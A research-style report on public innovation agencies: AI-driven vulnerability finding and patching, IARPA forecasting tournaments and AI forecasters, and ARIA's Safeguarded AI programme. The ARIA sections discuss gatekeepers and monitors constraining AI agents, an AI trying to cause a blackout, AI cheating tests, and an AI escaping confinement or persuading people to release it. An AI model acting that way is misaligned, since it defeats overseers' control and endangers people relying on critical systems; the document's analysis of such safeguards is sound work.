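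Other infrastructure companies have been harder to persuade. Nighswander said that Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five". Some companies did not understand how the technology would work on their equipment or thought their own staff were good enough, and others could not get permission to use it. Cost was another obstacle. DARPA had made its systems free to copy, but somebody still had to pay to run them and check the results. Zhang and colleagues point out that the contest systems ran on large cloud budgets that few volunteer maintainers could afford. They recommend that future contests include a track with limited resources and involve maintainers from the start in planning how the systems will be used.

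Maintainers were also receiving more reports than they could handle, many of them low-quality and written by AI. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Even a checked report leaves the maintainer to repair the flaw.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

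In April 2026, eight months after the final, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that over 99% of the flaws it had found so far were still unpatched. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release, but gave access through Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

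Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Repairs were much slower in the more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic was scanning itself. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports because they needed time to write patches.

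The figures below come from Anthropic's public record of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. A message on the security site Openwall (2026) quotes the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

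Over those 164 days Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. The true backlog is somewhat smaller than these rates imply, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and decide that others are not worth fixing. More than 3,000 of the reports also went out without an independent check, so some may be wrong. But outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so most of the backlog is probably real. Another 30,000 or so possible flaws were still unchecked.

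In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic has since published details of many repaired flaws in named programs, which outsiders can check. These details answer part of his objection, but they cannot show whether a cheaper model would have found the same flaws.

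Several finalists in DARPA's contest were also unimpressed. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said that companies might unknowingly spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude and get little useful information. Both work for firms with competing systems, and Nighswander's firm, Theori, sells its system commercially. Still, a small hospital supplier is more likely to use a cheap tool that finds many flaws than an expensive one that finds a few more.

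### What DARPA added

Even without DARPA, AI companies would almost certainly have developed models that find software flaws. Finding flaws draws on the same skills as writing programs, which the companies were already selling models to do, and the contest's systems depended on the companies' models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Code, which had no special training in security, correctly repaired 33 of the 63 planted flaws for about $120 in model fees, though the researchers gave it the proofs. DARPA probably brought automatic flaw-finding forward by months rather than years.

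The contest's emphasis on repair is more distinctive. A patch was worth three times as much as a proof at a time when, according to Carney, most automation work was about discovery. But companies were moving towards repair by 2026. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, business customers used the Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They were mostly fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

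The strongest case for the contest is that it made seven complete systems public, along with a detailed analysis of why they failed. A company had little reason to release either, and companies competing to sell security tools would probably not have published the analysis. Attackers can study the systems too, but this probably adds little harm because capable commercial models are now widely available. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the British government's most difficult hacking test.

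The case that the work would not have happened without DARPA is stronger for HACMS than for either contest. A company earns little from proving that a military helicopter's software compartments are secure if the Pentagon does not ask for such proofs when it buys equipment. DARPA paid for the work when demand was low, and the result becomes more valuable as AI gets better at finding flaws, because a secure compartment limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. But most of that value will be lost unless the Pentagon starts to require such proofs.

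### Installing the fixes

Releasing a patch can temporarily make computers that have not installed it less safe, because attackers can study the patch to learn what it repairs and then break into those computers (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, 2026). AI speeds up this work. The programmer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn even small public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the details secret until a patch is ready gives less protection than it used to (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

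Operators still have good reasons to be careful. A hospital or power company often runs customised equipment, and a patch that worked elsewhere may make it fail. AI-written patches are another reason for care. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested two leading models of mid-2026 on six complex, serious flaws. The models seldom removed a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reported that benchmarks often fail to tell a real repair from one that only stops the crash. Carney told Cybersecurity Dive that much of his conversation with infrastructure operators is about checking patches, which the contest's systems had to learn to do.

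*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes industry coalitions formed to secure open-source software, but these coalitions can't install updates on other organisations' machines. On 17 November 2026 the senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the director of national intelligence about the problem. In their letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), they said that in October AI had uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites, and that governments and companies had shut down sites to repair them. Even when a fix exists, the senators wrote, testing and installing it across connected systems "can take weeks or months".

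Suppose it takes one day to find a flaw, 14 days to write and review a patch, and 60 days to install it everywhere. If AI made the first two steps instantaneous, the total would fall from 75 days to 60, or by 20%. Halving the installation time would save 30 days, or 40%. Only the 14-day figure is based on real data. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch.

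The senators want a new national grand challenge to show that AI can shorten the whole period from discovering a critical flaw to effectively protecting systems against it. They also want ways to shield exposed systems immediately, while operators test the permanent fix. The AI Cyber Challenge timed teams only until they submitted a patch, so it did not reward installing that patch on, for example, a hospital's computers.

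## Forecasting threats: IARPA's prediction tournaments

In the United States, intelligence analysts are largely responsible for foreseeing threats early enough to prepare for them, but for decades hardly anyone measured how good they were at it. Critics judged the agencies by a handful of famous failures. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that nobody can tell whether this criticism is fair, because the agencies do not systematically check their estimates against what happened. Many officials resist such checks. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that these officials would rather review an analyst's work than score the result. Analysts also tend to write that an event is "likely", which makes their forecasts hard to mark wrong.

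IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research body, began working on the problem in 2010. Jason Matheny, who later directed it, told The Cipher Brief that companies would arrive with slides showing that they could have predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001. IARPA instead asked researchers to predict future events and scored their predictions. Such tournaments eventually made up perhaps a quarter of its research.

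### Keeping score

The best-known tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), ran from 2011 to 2015. It aimed to find better ways to collect and combine probabilities from many people, according to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*. IARPA chose five teams from universities and industry, as members of one team recall in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. The teams all answered the same questions, each with a deadline and a clear outcome, such as whether a country would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date.

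The teams chose their own methods. Draper, an engineering laboratory in Massachusetts, led a team whose software gave more weight to forecasts from people with a good record in the relevant field. IARPA compared every team with the unweighted average of a control group's forecasts, and wanted the teams to beat it by 20% in the first year and 50% by the fourth.

The measure was the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, the scorer squares the error in the probability of each answer and adds the two. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and always saying 50% earns 0.5. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event happens on the last of them. A forecaster says 40% for the first 60 days and 90% after that:

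1. On each of the first 60 days the score is (0.4 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.72.
2. On each of the last 40 days it is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
3. The average is (60 × 0.72 + 40 × 0.02) ÷ 100 = 0.44.

Lower scores are better, and exaggeration raises a forecaster's score on average. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.42, and one who says 90% can expect 0.50. Averaging scores over days weakens the incentive to report the true chance when a question asks whether something will happen by a deadline. If the event happens early, the question closes and the first few forecasts determine the whole score. If it never happens, those forecasts are only a small part of the average. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected scores by starting too high.

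### What made people more accurate

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. By Tetlock's account, it beat the control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different working conditions so it could measure which conditions improved the forecasts.

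Less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy. It taught them to watch for common biases and to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. The Institute for Progress cites a gain of about 14% over a year. The project's own analysis of all four years found 6 to 11%, which is still large for such brief training. Volunteers who discussed questions in teams also did better than those working alone, by 23% in the first year according to Tetlock.

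Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and grouped them into teams. They typically stayed in the top 2%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, whereas most would have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. They scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge than other volunteers, were more open-minded, and spent longer on their forecasts. A model of such traits, habits and working conditions had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it accounted for about 41% of the variation between forecasters. The superforecasters' later success came partly from having better teammates, not only from talent.

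The last improvement was an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. This second step, called extremising, makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. If ten people each say 70% for separate reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons would be more confident than any of them. One way to extremise is to square the odds, which turns 70% (7 to 3) into 84% (49 to 9).

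Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues argue in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that forecasts of unique events can be made measurably more accurate. They are responding to people who doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on such events. IARPA (2017) released millions of the project's forecasts, so outsiders can check the results.

### Did the volunteers beat analysts with secret information?

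The project's most famous result is that its forecasters were about 30% more accurate than analysts with access to secret information. The figure was leaked to David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, who reported it in November 2013.

The main published evidence is a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which used 139 questions to compare the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market. IARPA and the intelligence director's office had launched this market on a classified network in 2010. Officials used points instead of money to trade contracts that paid out if an event happened, so a price of 60 points for a contract paying 100 implied a chance of about 60%. The project's best method had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.15, which was 35% lower than the market's 0.23.

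Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, concluded that the gap between the project's volunteers and the analysts came partly from how each side combined its forecasts. The analysts' classified market had little trading, which makes prices less reliable. The volunteers' own market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. The volunteers had a large advantage only when the project's best algorithms combined their forecasts. Goldstein's team had also chosen the best of about twenty methods after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

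The winning forecast drew on thousands of volunteers, of whom only a few dozen were superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin originally credited it to superforecasters alone, as a 2017 paper by the project's leaders had, but corrected this after a reader objected. Another reader pointed out that the analysts may not have been experts on the questions they answered, since a specialist on the Horn of Africa could bet on the price of the rouble.

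The evidence supports a more modest claim, that volunteers without secret information can match a market of analysts who have it, and can beat it with good algorithms. This is useful because volunteers and algorithms are cheap. The study did not put the analysts' forecasts through the same algorithm, so it does not show that secret information is worthless. Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies of whether forecasters beat experts in general. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In an unpublished study that compared a crowd of each, forecasters had an advantage of about 3%.

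### Why the forecasts rarely reached decisions

The classified market attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found the market more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. But they had to have readers convert the reports' wording into percentages, and the readers' own opinions may have influenced the numbers. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, added that the market's users had chosen to take part and received regular feedback, while report writers often work to a deadline and cannot update their forecasts. Analysts may also forecast better than their reputation suggests. Mandel wrote in Policy Options that he and a colleague had scored forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts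 and found grounds for "cautious optimism".

The market's accuracy made little difference to whether anyone used it. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 officials who knew the market or ACE. One estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime. None knew of any attempt to put forecasts from ACE-style polls into a report, though the agencies did circulate the project's training. Matheny told The Cipher Brief that the forecasting technology had spread throughout the intelligence agencies, but said he had no unclassified example, so there may have been uses the interviewees had not heard of.

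The market never had a permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was not a research agency's job, and the funding ended in 2020.

Of the 25 officials, 60% cited bureaucratic obstacles, 56% a lack of interest among decision-makers and 48% ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned that the tools were hard to use, and only 8% mentioned that people distrusted methods they could not follow. One official thought middle managers would fear a record of their mistakes. Another had assumed the market was for "people who were bored in the IC who did not have an actual job". The percentages are rough, because the interviewers asked how to make future programmes last and inferred the obstacles from the answers. They had also found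 many of the officials through earlier forecasting projects.

The most serious objection came from an official who said that big decisions seldom depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. Matheny takes the opposite view in the opening quotation of the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*. He argues that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, so improving forecasts by even a percentage point would be worth tens of billions. His argument assumes that leaders would have acted on the better forecast. Many interviewees thought the forecasts needed a senior official to ask for them, and 60% favoured requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement. Others feared that this requirement would become a formality.

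### Disasters decades away

Even a government that used these forecasts would get little help in choosing which defences to research, because most ACE questions closed within about a year. That is enough notice to move existing vaccines, but research can take much longer. DARPA made its first award to Moderna seven years before the company had a COVID-19 vaccine.

Scoring also works badly for rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. If nothing happens that year, their Brier scores are 0.0002 and 0.000002. The difference would hardly show on a leaderboard, yet the first estimate could justify ten times as much spending on defence. Even ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show which forecaster was right.

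In 2022 Tetlock and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated risks up to 2100 and tried to persuade one another. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together. The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 9%, and the median expert in the relevant field put it at 20%. For human extinction, the figures were 1% and 6%.

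Nobody can score those answers yet, but some of the tournament's short-term questions have closed, and both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and experts about 9%, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it that July. Superforecasters' low estimates of the danger from AI therefore deserve less trust than their record on elections and wars might suggest, although a forecaster can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right about the danger.

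Matheny thought a main purpose of the tournaments was to find out what nobody can forecast. IARPA's researchers failed to beat the markets at predicting financial events. He thought disease outbreaks were more promising, because no company makes billions by forecasting them.

### AI forecasters

After ACE, IARPA launched the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which combined human and machine forecasts. IARPA also ran a public contest with prizes for accuracy and lead time, which its parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), described in *IARPA Announces the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge to Improve Crowdsourced Forecasts*. Machines have since caught up with most human forecasters.

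*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a contest on a public forecasting site. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, and AFP reported that none had won the cup before. De Neufville argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

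Metaculus also compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
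| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer result was a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July, based on a separate test.

AI could remove one weakness of the classified market, which depended on busy officials finding time to trade. Bots could forecast on a secure network at any hour and write out their reasons. The market gave only percentages, and at least one interviewee had wanted reasons too. The quality of the bots would matter more than how many there were, because a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals. Officials would still have to be willing to use the forecasts, even if they were better.

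### IARPA after the 2025 reorganisation

IARPA still exists, but its work has shifted towards immediate needs. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, announced a reorganisation that ODNI (2025) said would shrink her office by more than 40%. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, she told IARPA to address "near-term gaps and problems" instead of long-term concepts that might never prove relevant.

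Gabbard also abolished the Strategic Futures Group, whose main job was to write a report on global trends every four years. ODNI said the group had neglected its purpose and that its draft 2025 report promoted a political agenda. ODNI also scaled back its centre for weapons proliferation and biosecurity, arguing that other staff already monitored proliferation and that global health was outside ODNI's core mission.

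The five programmes that IARPA opened in April 2026 aim to extract information from sources such as satellite imagery, circuit designs and online videos. In July, it launched an online marketplace where intelligence agencies can find products companies have already developed (IARPA, 2026). The agency now sits within ODNI's Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology. Closer contact with users may help the agency's results get past the stage at which the prediction market failed, but the reorganisation leaves fewer people whose job is to look ten years ahead.

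Congress may give IARPA some longer-term work. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require IARPA to study how the intelligence agencies' use of AI could contribute to accidental escalation, and what could go wrong when hostile AI systems interact with American ones. Another clause would ban intelligence staff from prediction markets on matters they know about through non-public information. That ban could also prevent the agencies from reviving their own internal markets, unless the final law exempts them.

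## Mathematical guarantees for AI systems: ARIA's Safeguarded AI

In 2024 ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop a defence against the dangers of advanced AI, though forecasters still disagree about how great those dangers will be. The programme aimed to let people use powerful AI in systems such as power grids, with a mathematical proof that the AI would stay within agreed limits. Within two years ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and turned to proving that software and hardware are secure.

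### An agency with unusual freedom

Parliament created ARIA through a 2022 Act, and the agency opened the next year with an initial £800 million. The Act exempts it from public procurement rules, so its programme directors can choose suppliers much as a private company would. The Act also lets ARIA favour research with a high risk of failure, and ministers cannot close the agency for its first ten years. The National Audit Office still audits ARIA's accounts.

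ARIA's most disputed exemption is from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request documents from most British public bodies. Ministers argued that requests would burden a small staff, but DARPA is subject to the equivalent American law. Because of the exemption, most of what outsiders know about Safeguarded AI comes from what ARIA has chosen to publish.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current plan, begins by listing ARIA's three conditions for a programme. The work must change people's view of what is possible, have the potential for very large social and economic returns, and be unlikely to happen without ARIA. The last condition later determined what happened to the programme's largest planned grant.

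### The original plan

The first programme director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad". With a large group of other researchers, he described the approach in a 2024 paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions could affect its surroundings
- a specification of which outcomes are acceptable
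- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI's proposal meets the specification in every situation the model allows

Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a small, simple program can check each step. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking it is easier, as with a completed sudoku. ARIA (2025) described the intended product as a "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents.

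The plan also had a political aim. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration in industry would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Without that consensus, developers could choose not to use one.

ARIA divided the work among several groups. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, 22 theory projects were to contribute to a single dissertation-length document defining the mathematical languages for models, specifications and proofs. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised £14.2 million for software developers to turn the theory into tools. In April 2025 nine teams, two of them led by Oxford researchers, began work on applications (University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025)). Possible uses included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. One new or existing organisation was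 to do the machine-learning work.

### A small power grid

A simplified grid shows what such a proof would cover. British grids run at 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds supply. Suppose an AI on a small island operates a battery for profit, charging it when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive. Let *x* be the frequency's distance from 50 Hz, *u* the power in megawatts (MW) that the battery supplies, negative when it charges, and *w* any unexpected surplus or shortage. Apart from the 50 Hz, the numbers in this example are invented.

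1. In the world model, the distance one second later is *x* + 0.01(*u* + *w*). The surprise *w* is never more than 20 MW in either direction, and the battery can supply or absorb up to 30 MW.
2. The specification requires *x* to stay between −0.5 and 0.5.
3. Every second the AI proposes a value for *u*. The worst surprise can shift the frequency by 0.2 Hz (0.01 × 20), so the gatekeeper accepts the proposal only if *x* + 0.01*u* is between −0.3 and 0.3.
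4. If the proposal fails, the gatekeeper uses *u* = −50*x* instead. This always passes, because *x* + 0.01*u* is then 0.5*x*, which cannot exceed 0.25 in either direction.

If the frequency starts within its limits, it will still be within them a second later, and the same reasoning applies to every second after that. The proof holds for any AI, even one that tries to cause a blackout. At 50.3 Hz, for example, the AI can charge the battery or leave it idle, but the gatekeeper will stop it from adding 10 MW to a grid that already has too much power.

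The guarantee depends on the model being right. Suppose the frequency is already at its lower limit when a 40 MW power station fails. The gatekeeper's fallback adds 25 MW, but the frequency still drops to 0.65 Hz below target. A less obvious mistake can also break the guarantee. If the battery reacts one second late, a 20 MW shortage lasting four seconds followed by a 20 MW surplus lasting three can push the frequency from 50 Hz to 50.625 Hz, even if the gatekeeper uses its fallback throughout.

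ARIA therefore wanted guarantees that included probabilities. If the chance of a surprise above 20 MW is at most one in a billion each second, the chance of the frequency leaving its limits is at most about 3% a year, since a year has 31.5 million seconds. But the one-in-a-billion figure would have to come from engineers' records of past failures, and the proof cannot show that those records reliably predict future failures.

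### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The grid is an easy case because engineers know its physics. A guarantee for a more general AI requires a model of more of the world. Proving that an AI's advice would never help someone make a biological weapon, or never mislead a minister, would require a model of biology or human behaviour that nobody has.

Supporters reply that a model can be rough as long as it errs on the side of caution. ARIA's theorists were looking for ways to represent a range of possibilities, including those to which nobody can assign a probability. In the grid example, engineers who distrusted the 20 MW limit could raise it to 30 MW and still find a proof, although the battery would have to run at full power near the edges of the permitted range. Above 30 MW no proof exists, because the battery could not offset a surprise that large if it lasted. For a system as complicated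 as a national economy, a model cautious enough to be safe might allow the gatekeeper to approve almost nothing.

Operators can also check the model while the system is running. Ammann proposes monitoring whether new observations fit the model, and combining an AI controller with a monitor and a simpler backup. This approach suits power grids, where operators can return to conventional methods. It would help much less where the first mistake is irreversible, as with the release of a pathogen.

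### Specifications that miss what matters

Even a perfect model does not help if people specify the wrong thing. The specification for the island grid mentions only frequency. If the AI could also disconnect customers, it could keep the frequency at exactly 50 Hz by cutting off a hospital. The same problem affects ordinary software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe this, but ARIA agrees.

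ARIA's plan includes tools that would help people express what they want and look for cases they have forgotten. ARIA has also sought social scientists to study how groups with different interests could agree on acceptable risks. A specification can be fairly modest, such as a limit on how much an AI's action raises the chance of a particular harm compared with doing nothing. This avoids the need to define a good world mathematically, but people still have to identify the harm.

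AI would probably help to write the models and specifications, and a proof checker cannot verify that these describe what people really want. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit from AI still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. One of the open questions she lists is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

These objections are very strong against guaranteeing the behaviour of a general-purpose AI in the open world, but much weaker for a narrow system with well-understood physics and a short list of things that must never happen. The original plan depended on success with narrow systems persuading governments and companies to restrict general-purpose AI.

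### Why ARIA stopped the machine-learning work

The machine-learning strand was meant to give AI the skills the rest of the plan required, such as writing world models and finding proofs. ARIA intended to award £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a single non-profit organisation. ARIA had already paid a few teams to spend three and a half months developing proposals, and the deadline for full applications was 1 October 2025.

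In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that companies would soon develop many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help, and he told colleagues that they would more likely than not choose nobody for the grant. ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible. He agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

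The decision was reasonable on ARIA's own terms, since the work no longer met the condition of being unlikely to happen without the agency. However, it meant giving up another aim in ARIA's call for applications, which was for the new organisation to set an example in governance and security. AI companies had made their models better at mathematics, but this did not create a non-profit laboratory with strict rules on how to handle powerful AI.

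ARIA then cancelled the second round of funding for applications in physical systems but let existing projects finish. One of these, on pharmaceutical supply chains, had included interviews with more than 80 people in the industry. ARIA said it cancelled the round because AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If anyone can use a powerful model through an ordinary chat service, a gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to have one.

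In 2026 Dalrymple became a technical adviser to the programme and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, replaced him as director. The new plan, published in May, differs from the first in its aims as well as its methods:

| | First plan, 2024 | Second plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | Decisions made by AI agents | Software, hardware and control systems, often made by AI |
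| Who develops the AI | A non-profit with an £18m grant | Mainly frontier AI companies |
| First applications | Energy, clinical trials, telecommunications | Cybersecurity |
| How it would reduce risk | Powerful AI operates only through gatekeepers | Society becomes harder to harm |

Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The £18 million went to a larger set of open-source tools meant to let many AI agents work on a proof at once while a small human team supervises them. The tools would include a database that accepts a new claim only after checking its proof. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

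### Eight projects on secure software

The new direction builds on HACMS, DARPA's demonstration of a helicopter that hackers could not take over. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA. Formal verification has spread slowly since then, largely because it takes so much labour. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters, Ammann points out that verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take some 2,900 person-years.

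AI could greatly reduce this cost. ARIA's cybersecurity call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites a 2025 test in which ordinary language models had to write code from 12,504 specifications and prove that the code met them. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of the popular language Rust, and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians use.

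ARIA offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which would build and verify software, and one independent "red team", which would attack it. Each blue team would get £2.5–3.5 million and work in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, the blue team builds a component and proves that it has certain security properties.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break it, having watched the whole process.
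3. In the last week, the blue team studies the results and agrees a new target with ARIA.

The red team tries to expose false assumptions behind the proofs. The budgets show how far ARIA expects AI to replace human labour. A blue team would typically have only two to four people, but could spend an average of up to £200,000 on computing per cycle. Over eight cycles, that is up to £1.6 million, about half of a typical grant.

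ARIA chose eight projects and gave them a total of £22 million. Their targets range from software for containing AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. The call had also suggested as targets the barriers between the internet and critical infrastructure, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers, where a flaw could cast doubt on every proof that relies on them.

By early December 2026, ARIA had apparently published no results from the eight projects. Work was due to begin on 1 September, so a team that started on time would have completed one cycle and would be finishing the building stage of its second. ARIA is still accepting applications for more blue teams. Innovate UK Business Connect listed 31 October as the cut-off for the second batch.

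### Overtaken again

On 22 October 2026, before the first cycle was due to end, Anthropic published a result close to what ARIA was trying to achieve. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs covered the compiled code that computers run. Verifying compiled code is harder than verifying source code but more useful, because translating source code can introduce flaws. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

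*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the size of the proofs in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. Neither number is much evidence of security, because a library can have every property that Claude proved and still give wrong answers. Keles is optimistic about the field but warns that verified systems can still have bugs. The result does show that proofs have become cheap enough for a company to verify well over a hundred libraries in a single project.

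ARIA's experience shows both the value and the limits of the ARPA model when a field moves this fast. A few people stopped an £18 million grant in a couple of conversations, without convening a panel or defending the original plan. An agency bound to a fixed schedule might have spent years paying for abilities that companies were about to sell. But ARIA could not prevent companies from overtaking its next plan too. It wrote the call in May, the teams were due to start in September, and by late October a company had tested much of the central idea.

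Eight-week cycles should help, because teams can move on from targets that companies have reached. ARIA will probably add most where companies have little to gain, such as in independent attacks on verified systems, or in working with water and power utilities to find out which properties matter to them. It also plans to help teams get their software into use, which HACMS struggled to do. Ammann has yet to settle who will maintain the open-source tools after 2027. ARIA has no buyer equivalent to Project BioShield.

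The relationship with AI companies also creates a risk. Dalrymple hoped the companies would train their models on ARIA's tools, because a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests. Better training would make the tools more useful, but it could also make frontier models more capable in general, increasing the danger that first motivated the programme. The effect is likely to be small, since the companies are already investing heavily in mathematical reasoning.

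### Does verified software make advanced AI safer?

Verified software could reduce the danger from advanced AI in at least two ways. It could make power and water supplies harder for attackers with AI to shut down, and it could prevent an AI agent from exploiting a bug to escape the part of a computer it is confined to.

But most of the original problem remains. A proof about the software surrounding a neural network does not cover what the network has learned, so a computer can run the network as its designers intended and still produce dangerous instructions. An AI inside a secure compartment can still persuade a person to let it out, or misuse access that its owner gave it. The cybersecurity work also does not stop someone from using AI to design a pathogen.

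ARIA acknowledges some of these limits. Its case for the cybersecurity projects excludes deception of staff, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers, and attacks that read secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. It estimates that only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks comes from the kind that verified software could stop. Even that share overstates the possible savings, because criminals who could no longer exploit bugs would put more effort into tricking people.

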